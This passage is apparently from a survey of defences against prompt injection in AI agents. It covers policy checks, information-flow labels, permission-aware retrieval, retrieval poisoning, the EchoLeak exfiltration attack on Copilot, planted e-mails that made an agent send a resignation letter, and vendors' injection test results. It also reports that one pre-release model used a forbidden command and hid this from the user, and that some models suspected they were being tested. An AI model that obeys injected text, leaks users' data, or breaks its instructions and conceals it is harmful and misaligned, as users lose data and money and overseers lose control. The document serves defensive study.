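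The solver can detect an expansion but not whether the user's task or an attacker caused it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints. Requiring approval prevents this only if the approver refuses the expansions an attacker caused. The developer can give the decision to a person, write approval rules for particular tools, or have the software accept or reject every expansion.

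On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent's model and the policy model. The software approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts had no effect. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules and how well the code enforced them. With only the initial policy, the rate was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed this person was alert to security and would reject a malicious recipient.

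Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would face few questions. Shi and colleagues also report that the agent remained about as useful as before, although Narisetty and colleagues found that utility fell considerably when a much smaller model wrote the policies.

These figures exclude two of AgentDojo's attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the agent recommend a different hotel. Shi and colleagues left them out because an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person in the same way. Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only permitted calls or that change only the agent's written answer.

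On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the policy model permitted them. Handwritten rules blocked them all. Progent also helped agents whose models already resisted injections. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, which suggests that developers can usefully combine a better model with an external check.

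### Tracking where a value came from

Without a list of approved accounts, the software can't distinguish an account number the user typed from one in an e-mail. Information-flow labels, which work like CaMeL's tags, make this distinction possible by recording each value's trust level and who may see it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for agents. If a value *v* is derived from *x*₁ to *xₙ*, it takes the lowest trust among them, and only people who may read all of them may read the result:

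trust(*v*) = min(trust(*x*₁), …, trust(*xₙ*))

readers(*v*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*xₙ*)

The first line works like Biba's low-water-mark rule, applied to values. The software checks the labels before each tool call. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers, a condition that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls permitted flow.

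In the plumber's case, the user's request is trusted and has no restriction on readers. The invoice is untrusted because it arrived by e-mail, and its permitted readers are the user and the plumber. The model derives the account number from both:

trust(account) = min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted

readers(account) = everyone ∩ {user, plumber} = {user, plumber}

The software blocks the payment because it requires a trusted account number and this one isn't trusted. The software would also stop the agent from e-mailing the number to the user's accountant, who isn't a permitted reader. As with CaMeLoT's rule, it blocks payment of the genuine invoice as well as the forged one unless the system has an approved list or the user's confirmation.

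In an undivided agent, the software can't determine which parts of the context the model used for a call, so the safe assumption is that the model used all of it. Once the agent has read a single e-mail, all its later calls become untrusted, even a payment to an account number the user typed.

Costa and colleagues measured how much this assumption reduces the useful work an agent can do. They ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks, first as an ordinary agent and then with the label check. They also tested Fides, which they designed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

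| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no check | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label check | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with label check | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent completed fewer than half as many banking tasks with the check as without it. In many of these tasks, as with the plumber's invoice, the agent has to read a file and act on its contents. It completed almost as many travel tasks as before, because the policy let many travel tools run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked.

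Fides recovered part of the loss by using a technique from the designs that plan first. It hides a result behind a variable name only if the result would lower the trust level of the planner's context, so the planner still sees everything else. The call and its arguments can then have different labels. A policy for messages might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text, so the agent could send a colleague a summary of a web page.

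When the planner needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, Fides can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and record in the label that the answer carries only one bit. The developer may decide that one untrusted bit is too little to carry an injection and let the planner act on the answer. On average, Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

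By Costa and colleagues' own count, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against either agent with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. But the researchers marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attackers will write. The labels also track only the direct movement of data. If the agent sends a harmless message only when a secret condition holds, someone watching its actions can infer the secret, and the check won't detect the leak.

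*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep one model and one context without assuming that everything in the context influences the next call. Before each step, a screener selects the parts of the conversation that matter for that call. The software combines the labels of those parts and hides any other part whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. The model then chooses its next call based on what remains. If the call violates the policy for its tool, the software asks the user to confirm it.

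Suppose the agent has summarised a user's morning mail, and the user then types an account number and asks the agent to pay the rent to it. The screener selects only the typed message, which is trusted. The software hides the mail from the model and lets the payment through without asking the user to confirm it. In the plumber's case, the screener has to select the invoice, so the payment is untrusted and the user must confirm it. The demand for a deposit is no less trusted than the invoice, so it may stay visible to the model. The model may act on it, but the user would also have to confirm the extra payment.

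The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. The network judged only 81% of its test cases correctly, but the screener's errors don't let untrusted text influence the agent's actions unnoticed. If it wrongly leaves out the invoice, the software hides the invoice and the agent can't find the account number. If it wrongly includes an e-mail, the user gets an unnecessary question.

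Zhong and colleagues report that their system, RTBAS, stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and reduced utility under attack by less than 2%. They assume that the developer has labelled the tools' results and written a policy for each tool.

### Adding the check to an existing agent

A design that plans first requires a developer to rebuild the agent around an orchestrator. A check on tool calls can go between the agent's existing model and tools, which may be its main attraction for companies that already use agents. With Progent, a developer can add the check to the agent's code in a few lines. A user who can't change the code can instead run Progent as a proxy, which relays traffic between the agent and the services it uses. The user only has to replace the addresses of the model and the tool servers with the proxy's address.

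Shi and colleagues tested the first method on agents built with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for developers, and the second on OpenHands, a finished coding agent. About 1% of attacks succeeded in each case. The proxy can't check tools built into the agent that never contact an outside server, but adding the check to the agent's code covers those tools as well. The method of installation therefore affects whether the system meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every attempt.

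Companies also have rules that hold for every task, such as a ban on sending customer records outside the firm. Progent applies these standing rules before the rules for the task, so a policy written by a model can't permit what the company forbids. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend Cedar and Open Policy Agent, two tools for writing and enforcing access rules, for checking agents' calls at scale. They would also send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is. Shi and colleagues think existing policy languages fit agents poorly, because an agent's permissions have to change with the task and with what it learns. The two views are compatible if an engine such as Cedar enforces the standing rules and a system such as Progent or Conseca supplies the rules that change.

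The systems that are easiest to add keep the least information about where a value came from. In Narisetty and colleagues' comparison, Progent works with an unmodified agent and RTBAS partly does, but Fides and CaMeL require a different planner or a rewritten agent. Progent's proxy receives the tool's name and arguments but doesn't track provenance. Narisetty and colleagues doubt that any layer outside the model could track it precisely, because such a layer has no access to how the model turned an e-mail into an argument. The layer could still treat every call as untrusted once the agent has read outside text, but that amounts to the label check on the ordinary agent, with the same loss of useful work.

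## The case for enforcing permissions at retrieval

By the time a policy check runs on a tool call, the model has already read the results of earlier calls. Companies that let agents search their internal files often worry that an agent will answer an employee's question from a document the employee isn't allowed to open. Advocates of permission-aware retrieval want ordinary software to apply the user's permissions during the search, so that the model never receives that document.

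### From a question to a context

Most agents of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for text related to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. To build the index, the software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the software turns it into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with each passage's vector *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

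similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The software ranks the passages by this score and copies the best few into the model's context. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a standard set-up in which passages are 512 tokens long and the model receives the top five. Comparing the query with every vector takes too long in large collections, so databases use approximate indexes that examine only some vectors and occasionally miss a good match.

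The score doesn't depend on who is asking. If the finance and legal departments share an index, a finance employee's question can bring up a legal memo simply because the memo matches best. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. For a user *u* and a collection *D*, they require the search to return only

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

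where θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the company's permission rule.

### Keeping the record out of the context

A model can't leak a retrieved record that never enters its context. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may reveal anything it receives, so they don't rely on instructions to keep a memo secret. Filtering the model's answers is also unreliable. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed from the answers any run of eight words that matched a protected document. This stopped the model from copying 20-token stretches, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B.

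In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson say that if a person can't get a record through the company's normal software, the agent acting for that person shouldn't get it either. The search therefore has to run with the user's permissions. Arceo and Narsing warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials, which may give access to far more files than any one employee is allowed to read. Such an agent is a confused deputy even when nobody has planted a malicious instruction.

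Arceo and Narsing tested their own system with three invented departments of 100 documents each. Employees of one department searched for documents belonging to another. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage, and with the check none did. They also tried 90 prompt injections, in which the employee worded the question to trick the system into releasing forbidden documents, and all of these failed. The check's success follows from the design, because the code that compares permissions ignores the wording of the question. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

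The check has to run on the company's server, since an employee with a modified app could otherwise skip it. The guarantee holds only if the login system identifies the user correctly, every passage is labeled with the right owner, and the database applies the filter. It doesn't cover anything the model learned in training.

### Before the search, after it, or in separate indexes

Suppose an employee asks "What prices did we agree with the plumbing firm?" and the agent's context has room for ten passages. Six of the ten best matches in the company's files come from legal and personnel folders that the employee may not read, which leaves four. The next six passages the employee may read are further down the ranking, and the last of them is in 30th place. The table assumes an exact search.

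| Method | Passages fetched | Passages the model receives | How many of the employee's ten best permitted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 10, including 6 forbidden | 4 |
| Filter after the search | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Filter after a wider search | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Filter before the search | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Filtering after the search keeps forbidden passages from the model but lowers recall, the share of the best permitted passages that the search finds. If the employee may read a fraction *p* of all passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the software must fetch about *k*/*p* passages to keep *k*. To keep ten, it must fetch about 25 if the employee may read 40% of passages, and about 1,000 if the employee may read 1%.

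Arceo and Narsing measured this loss by searching for the five best permitted passages and fetching 25 passages to filter. Filtering after the search found all five in a collection of 100 passages, but recall fell to 10% with 1,000 passages and to 0.2% with 50,000. They consider this a loss of usefulness only, because the filter still removes every forbidden passage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search insufficient on its own. The database has already released the forbidden passages by the time the filter runs, so one mistake in the filter exposes them to the model.

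Filtering before the search avoids releasing passages the user isn't permitted to see. *VADER* (2026) describes this as selecting the permitted passages first and then comparing the query with each one, which is accurate but slow if the selection is large. Many databases instead apply the filter while searching an approximate index. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) finds that narrow permissions reduce recall whether the filter runs before or after the search, although one database, Milvus, held up better than the others. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, but their claim that this removes the loss of recall entirely seems too optimistic in general. The search can compensate by examining more vectors. When one passage in a hundred passed the filter, *VADER* reports, the search sometimes had to examine up to 30 times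 more vectors for the same recall, depending on how the filter correlated with the query.

A company can also build a separate index for each permission group, so that a search never touches another group's passages. But groups share documents, and Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found in *HoneyBee* that one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Their system copies only some passages into several overlapping indexes. It used 1.4 times the storage of a shared index and answered queries up to six times faster than searching the shared index and then filtering the results.

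*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines these methods in an example where an insurance officer is allowed to see the claims in her own queue but not those in her colleagues' queues. The software filters passages by the permissions stored with them, checks the results again before the model receives them, and keeps the most restricted claims in a separate index.

### Stale permissions, summaries and caches

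A filter depends on accurate permissions. If the index stores a copy of the permissions with each passage, a policy change means updating every affected passage, and the search uses the old rules until the update finishes. Someone who left the legal team in the morning might still retrieve its memos in the afternoon. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) attribute this problem to keeping vectors in one database and permissions in another. They put both in a single PostgreSQL database, which checks each row's permissions itself. In their test on 50,000 documents, this removed the delay and the leaks between customers. The leaks were already rare, at 0.2% according to Liu, Wang and colleagues.

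Permissions can also be wrong from the start. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which some retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents had incorrect labels. Asking a language model to judge who may see what doesn't solve this. *ARBITER* (2025), a filter that does this, was correct in 85% of cases, but a simple fixed filter did better on a combined measure of missed and mistaken blocks.

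Even with correct permissions on every document, an agent can leak through text it has derived from them. Suppose it summarises a group chat between its owner, Alice and Bob together with a private chat between its owner and Alice. If the software stores the summary without a restriction, Bob can later retrieve what Alice said in private. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, gives the summary only the readers that all its sources have in common, the same rule that information-flow labels use:

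{owner, Alice, Bob} ∩ {owner, Alice} = {owner, Alice}

Bob then loses access to the whole summary, including the part from the group chat. The software can avoid this by writing a separate summary for each audience.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 generated conversation histories. Ordinary retrieval put forbidden items into 82% of contexts, while systems that checked the audience before ranking put none into 200,000 contexts. These systems also retrieved more of the items that the current participants were allowed to see, with recall 0.30 higher than ordinary retrieval, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. The test assumed that the messaging service correctly identified everyone in the conversation.

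Caches, which save earlier results to avoid repeating work, can leak in a similar way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of two users who both ask "What is my recent project status?" If the cache stores results under the text of the question alone, the second user gets the first user's results. Some caches reuse a complete answer for any similar question. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes repeating the search and reusing the answer only if the new passages largely match the old ones. This catches many outdated answers but does not reliably enforce permissions, because the passages can largely match even when the saved answer depends on one that the new user is not allowed to read.

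### Poisoned documents that the user may read

Permission filters protect a document's confidentiality by controlling who may read it, but they don't protect its integrity because they don't check whether anyone has tampered with it. For example, a plumber's invoice with an attacker's account number passes every permission filter because it is in the user's own mailbox.

Research on retrieval defences mostly measures access control and resistance to manipulation separately. Of the 118 papers that Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed, 26 mainly measured whether a system blocked access, and 47 mainly measured whether it resisted manipulation or credited its sources correctly. Success at one implies little about the other, because a system that never gives the answer an attacker wants could still quote private documents to anyone who asks.

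In retrieval poisoning, an attacker compromises the integrity of the collection by adding documents that the search will select for a certain question, so that the model gives the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) succeeded in 90% of cases with five planted texts per question in a collection of millions. The collection's size gave little protection because the model reads only the top few passages, and the attacker can write texts that match the question closely. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) outperformed earlier attacks with one planted text per question. However, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which the attacks became less effective as the collection grew.

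One family of defences isolates the retrieved passages from one another. RobustRAG, like the map-reduce pattern, divides the passages into groups, has a model answer from each group separately and combines the answers. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that the model in each group still reads the raw text. It proposes first converting every passage into structured claims, so that the components that act on the claims never see the attacker's wording, although a false claim could still get through.

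Other defences compare the passages and discard those that don't fit. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for outliers in a model's internal representations of them, and proves a limit on its filtering errors if most passages are not poisoned. It reports low attack success on three datasets, even when the attacker knew the whole pipeline, but not when the attacker could query the model that computes the representations. Other kinds of detector have done much worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which an attacker with full knowledge of the system got about 96% of poisoned documents past a detector.

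Filtering after the search also makes the assumption of an honest majority easier to break. An attacker needs five of ten passages to deny the honest ones a majority, but only two if the permission filter has left four. And comparing passages can't help when the answer appears in only one document. If the plumber's account number is only on the invoice, no other passage can contradict the forged one.

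*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines passages in a way that provably limits how far poisoned ones can shift the result, but it is designed for false content and not primarily for prompt injection. It also notes that a defence can reach a low attack success rate by refusing to answer, so researchers should set a minimum accuracy when they compare defences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that current defences still show substantial weaknesses on recent benchmarks.

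### EchoLeak

An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats, showed how an injection can leak documents without violating anyone's permissions. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives its discoverers' account. The attacker sent an employee an e-mail containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and put it in the same context as private company material. The instructions made the model write the most sensitive information it could find into the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent that information out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything.

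Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections missed the e-mail because the instructions seemed to address a human reader. The researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity rating as 9.3 out of 10.

Permission-aware retrieval would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both the e-mail and the private documents. Willison attributes the leak to the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out, which Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against. Separating the e-mail from the private documents would have broken this combination. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend dividing sources into trust tiers and answering each question from a single tier, using outside material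 only when the user asks for it. They ran no experiments, but a model that reads the attacker's e-mail without any private documents cannot leak their contents.

The separation has to cover the conversation history as well as new search results. Ravia notes that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages, so a private memo retrieved for one question would still be in the context when the attacker's e-mail was retrieved for the next. Keeping the tiers apart also prevents some useful work. For example, an employee who wants to answer a supplier's e-mail using the company's price list needs the model to use both together. Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging outside text and telling the model not to obey it, which would allow such answers but relies on the model to enforce the boundary.

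A fixed plan would not have been enough either, because the attack needed no tool calls beyond those for the employee's own question. A quarantined model that read the e-mail and the private documents together could still have put the image's address in its answer. A policy check on tool calls would also have missed the leak, because the browser, not a tool, loaded the image. Microsoft limited the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the approved list that would forward the request to the attacker.

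## The case for one agent with a hardened model

Permission filters, a fixed plan and a check on tool calls would each have missed EchoLeak. Defenders of the single agent can cite it as evidence that a model's resistance to injected instructions matters in any design. They would also let one model both plan and read, because many tasks people want done are hard to plan any other way.

### Tasks that take shape as the agent reads

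A planner can write the steps for "Pay the invoice the plumber e-mailed me" before anything opens the mailbox. Suppose the user writes instead, "The plumber has charged more than he quoted. Find out why and sort it out." The agent opens the invoice and finds a charge for a second visit. It checks the calendar, finds no such visit, and searches the mail for the original quotation. It can't tell whether to pay the bill or query it until it has done all this. This is a data-dependent task, which means nobody can know the right steps until something has read the untrusted data.

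A quarantined model could read the invoice and answer questions about it, but the planner would have to send it the right questions. If the quarantined model instead summarizes whatever seems important, the planner receives text that an attacker may have shaped, which is what the separation was meant to prevent.

Coding agents do this kind of work most of the time. An agent that is fixing a bug runs the tests, reads the error message, opens the file it names and perhaps looks up a library's documentation, and each result determines the next step. Browsing is similar. *Future Mode Part 2*, by Mark Berschadski of Google (2026), gives the example of a finance team whose agent logs into several billing sites, retrieves the invoices and reconciles them. If the agent finds a mismatch, its next step depends on what the mismatch is.

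OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges the risk of this freedom. The agent in the Atlas browser can read, click and type wherever the user can, which exposes it to injections in anything from calendar invitations to forum posts. OpenAI accepts that exposure and aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

### Training the model to resist

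One method trains the model to follow a hierarchy of instructions, in which an instruction's priority depends on its role in the agent's prompt. The developer trains it on examples in which a web page or tool result contradicts the user, and rewards it for doing what the user asked. This makes the model more likely to follow the user, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in which existing attacks still got past the hierarchy, with scores of 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

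Adversarial training adds successful attacks to a model's training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to ignore the injections that succeeded.

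In one attack found this way, a planted e-mail told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail while working on the request and sent the letter.

OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it has a good chance of finding weaknesses before they do. But training the agent on those weaknesses doesn't show how it will handle an attack that OpenAI's attacker never found, and OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update.

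### Adding layers

No developer discussed here relies on training alone. Anthropic describes two further layers in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a feature called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

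The e-mail demanding a 900-pound deposit would therefore have to get past a probe, get the model to follow it and then lead to a payment that the classifier accepts. If the probe, the model and the classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would succeed. But their mistakes may well be related. A demand written in a plumber's ordinary tone could get past the probe for the same reason that the model follows it, much as the EchoLeak e-mail got past Microsoft's classifier by seeming to address a person. Anthropic designed the probe and the classifier to fail independently, but its published results cover only the two combined, so they can't confirm this.

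Asking the user to confirm purchases and e-mails adds another layer of protection, but a weak one once the user tires of the questions. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges this problem and presents sandboxing in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly as a remedy. The sandbox restricts which files the agent can open and which network addresses it can reach, so the agent can work within those limits without asking each time.

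A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, which matters even when there is no attacker. The Opus 5 system card describes a near-final version of the model that had instructions not to fetch web pages with a certain command. It reasoned that the rule would be absurd if taken literally, used the command anyway and didn't tell the user. But a sandbox controls where the agent can connect, not why. If the agent may reach a bank's website, the sandbox can't distinguish a payment to a plumber from a payment to an attacker.

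### Measured resistance in 2026

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in coding, computer use (operating a screen by clicking and typing) and browser use. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The attacks on coding and computer use came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, while professional attackers wrote the injections for the browser test. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

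| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Claude Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, did far worse in the same tests without safeguards. Attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts in coding, 7.14% in computer use and 31.5% in the browser. Auto mode reduced the number of successful browser attacks from about 400 in 1,290 attempts to one, or 0.08%. This is the best evidence that imperfect layers can add up to a strong defence.

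The layers don't always help so much. In coding, probes reduced the attack success rate against Claude Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%. The quality of a layer evidently matters more than its presence. In an earlier browser test reported by Anthropic, an attacker combining known techniques succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

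The zero in the table, from 129 environments, is still consistent with a true share of breakable environments of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks and environments like those tested. The coding attacker had also practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5 itself. An adaptive attack, designed or optimised against the particular defence in place, can do much better than one transferred from other models.

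Comparisons between developers are scarce. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered injection only through known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The Opus 5 card includes a common test, which Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models, in 28 scenarios such as leaking private data or moving money. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, so this difference probably doesn't favor Claude.

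Progress has been fast but uneven. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every computer-use attack in its tests. VentureBeat reported that in the same kind of setting, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.6, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt, although no attack on it succeeded in coding. Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5 did so well, so the test may have become harder, but customers still couldn't assume that the newer model was safer. In the browser without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, a much higher rate than for Opus 5.

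The more recent models have at least kept the gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, a separate weakness. A newer problem, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), is that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

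### What repeated attempts reveal

Critics of model-level defences often cite Opus 4.5's attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues say these results come from coding environments, which seems to be a mistake. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. They also fit the system card's description of the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which measures success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. For coding with extended thinking, Anthropic reports success rates of 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

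The three figures are still useful for seeing what persistence does. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened in the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The observed figures are lower, especially at a hundred attempts. The most likely explanation is that *p* varies widely between scenarios. More attempts add little in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or where attacks almost never work.

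Suppose that each attack attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Observed | Every scenario alike | 63% vulnerable, 37% not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The fit is close, but other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would match the three numbers about as well. A thousand attempts, or a new kind of attack, might also succeed in the hard scenarios.

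Later results show the same concentration more directly. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 happened in one scenario, where about one attempt in thirteen worked. All 2,600 attempts on the other scenarios failed. In the browser, attacks succeeded in only 11 environments, where nearly half of the attempts worked, so the overall average of 3.7% is far too low for those environments and too high for the rest.

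A developer who can identify the weak scenarios can concentrate on those, perhaps by withholding a tool or requiring confirmation, but an attacker can look for them too. The formula also assumes that attempts don't improve. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed sooner than the formula predicts, even if the first attempt has little chance.

### Does a low rate count as protection?

Narisetty and colleagues grant that a hardened model is worth having as one layer, but they object that a defence whose chance of failure rises with every attempt "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". OpenAI's own statement supports this objection. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering, which people have learned to limit but not eliminate.

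Anthropic answers in the Opus 5 card that its tests deliberately favor the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the agent is set up and risks detection with every repeated attempt. This is a fair reply for an attacker pursuing one person, but it is weaker for one who posts a single injection on a popular page, which the same card notes can reach any agent that reads it. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If a million agents read the page and the injection worked at that rate, it would hijack 2,000 of them with only one attempt on each.

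A stronger reply is that no alternative offers a complete bound. The forged invoice gets past a fixed plan and a permission filter, and a policy check permits whatever its author failed to forbid. In each of these designs some model still reads the attacker's text, and a better model is less likely to write a false summary or, when quarantined, to pick the wrong message. This is a good reason to harden the model in a divided agent as well.

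Hardening a model doesn't give the same protection as fixing the agent's actions in a program. A program that contains one payment makes at most one payment, however many e-mails the attacker sends. Testing can't guarantee the same for a model that can call the payment tool after each message. The labs seem to accept this distinction in their advice to customers. Exame reports that Anthropic, in the documentation for its managed agents, says the model's behaviour is not a security control and tells customers to limit network access to the destinations the agent needs.

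OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This advice is sensible, but it discourages the open-ended work that makes a single agent attractive. The case for one model is strongest where the agent needs to explore and mistakes are easy to undo, as when it edits code in a sandbox and a person reviews the changes, and much weaker where the agent can empty a bank account.

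### Chrome's shielded critic

In Google's design for agents in Chrome, a single planner reads web pages, but another model can stop it. Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team explains the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The planner is a Gemini model, and Parker accepts that reading the web makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. Google trains it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on the page.

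Before each action, a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic judges whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback and the planner tries something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker says the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, but Chrome reverses their arrangement by letting the planner read untrusted data and shielding the critic.

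Not seeing the page protects the critic but also limits what it can check. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice, and the planted e-mail persuades the planner to transfer 900 pounds. The critic can reject an action plainly unrelated to the request, such as changing a password. But a payment fits the request, and because the critic hasn't seen the invoice, it may be unable to tell that the right amount is 180 pounds.

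Chrome's other main restriction limits which origins the agent can use. An origin is, roughly, a website as the browser identifies it. Browsers already prevent one origin from freely reading another's data, but an agent that moves between sites could carry data across that boundary. For each task, a gating function that receives no web content selects the relevant origins. The full design sorts these into origins the agent may only read and origins where it may also click and type. The browser can withhold content from all other origins, including an advertisement embedded in a relevant page. Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent could act.

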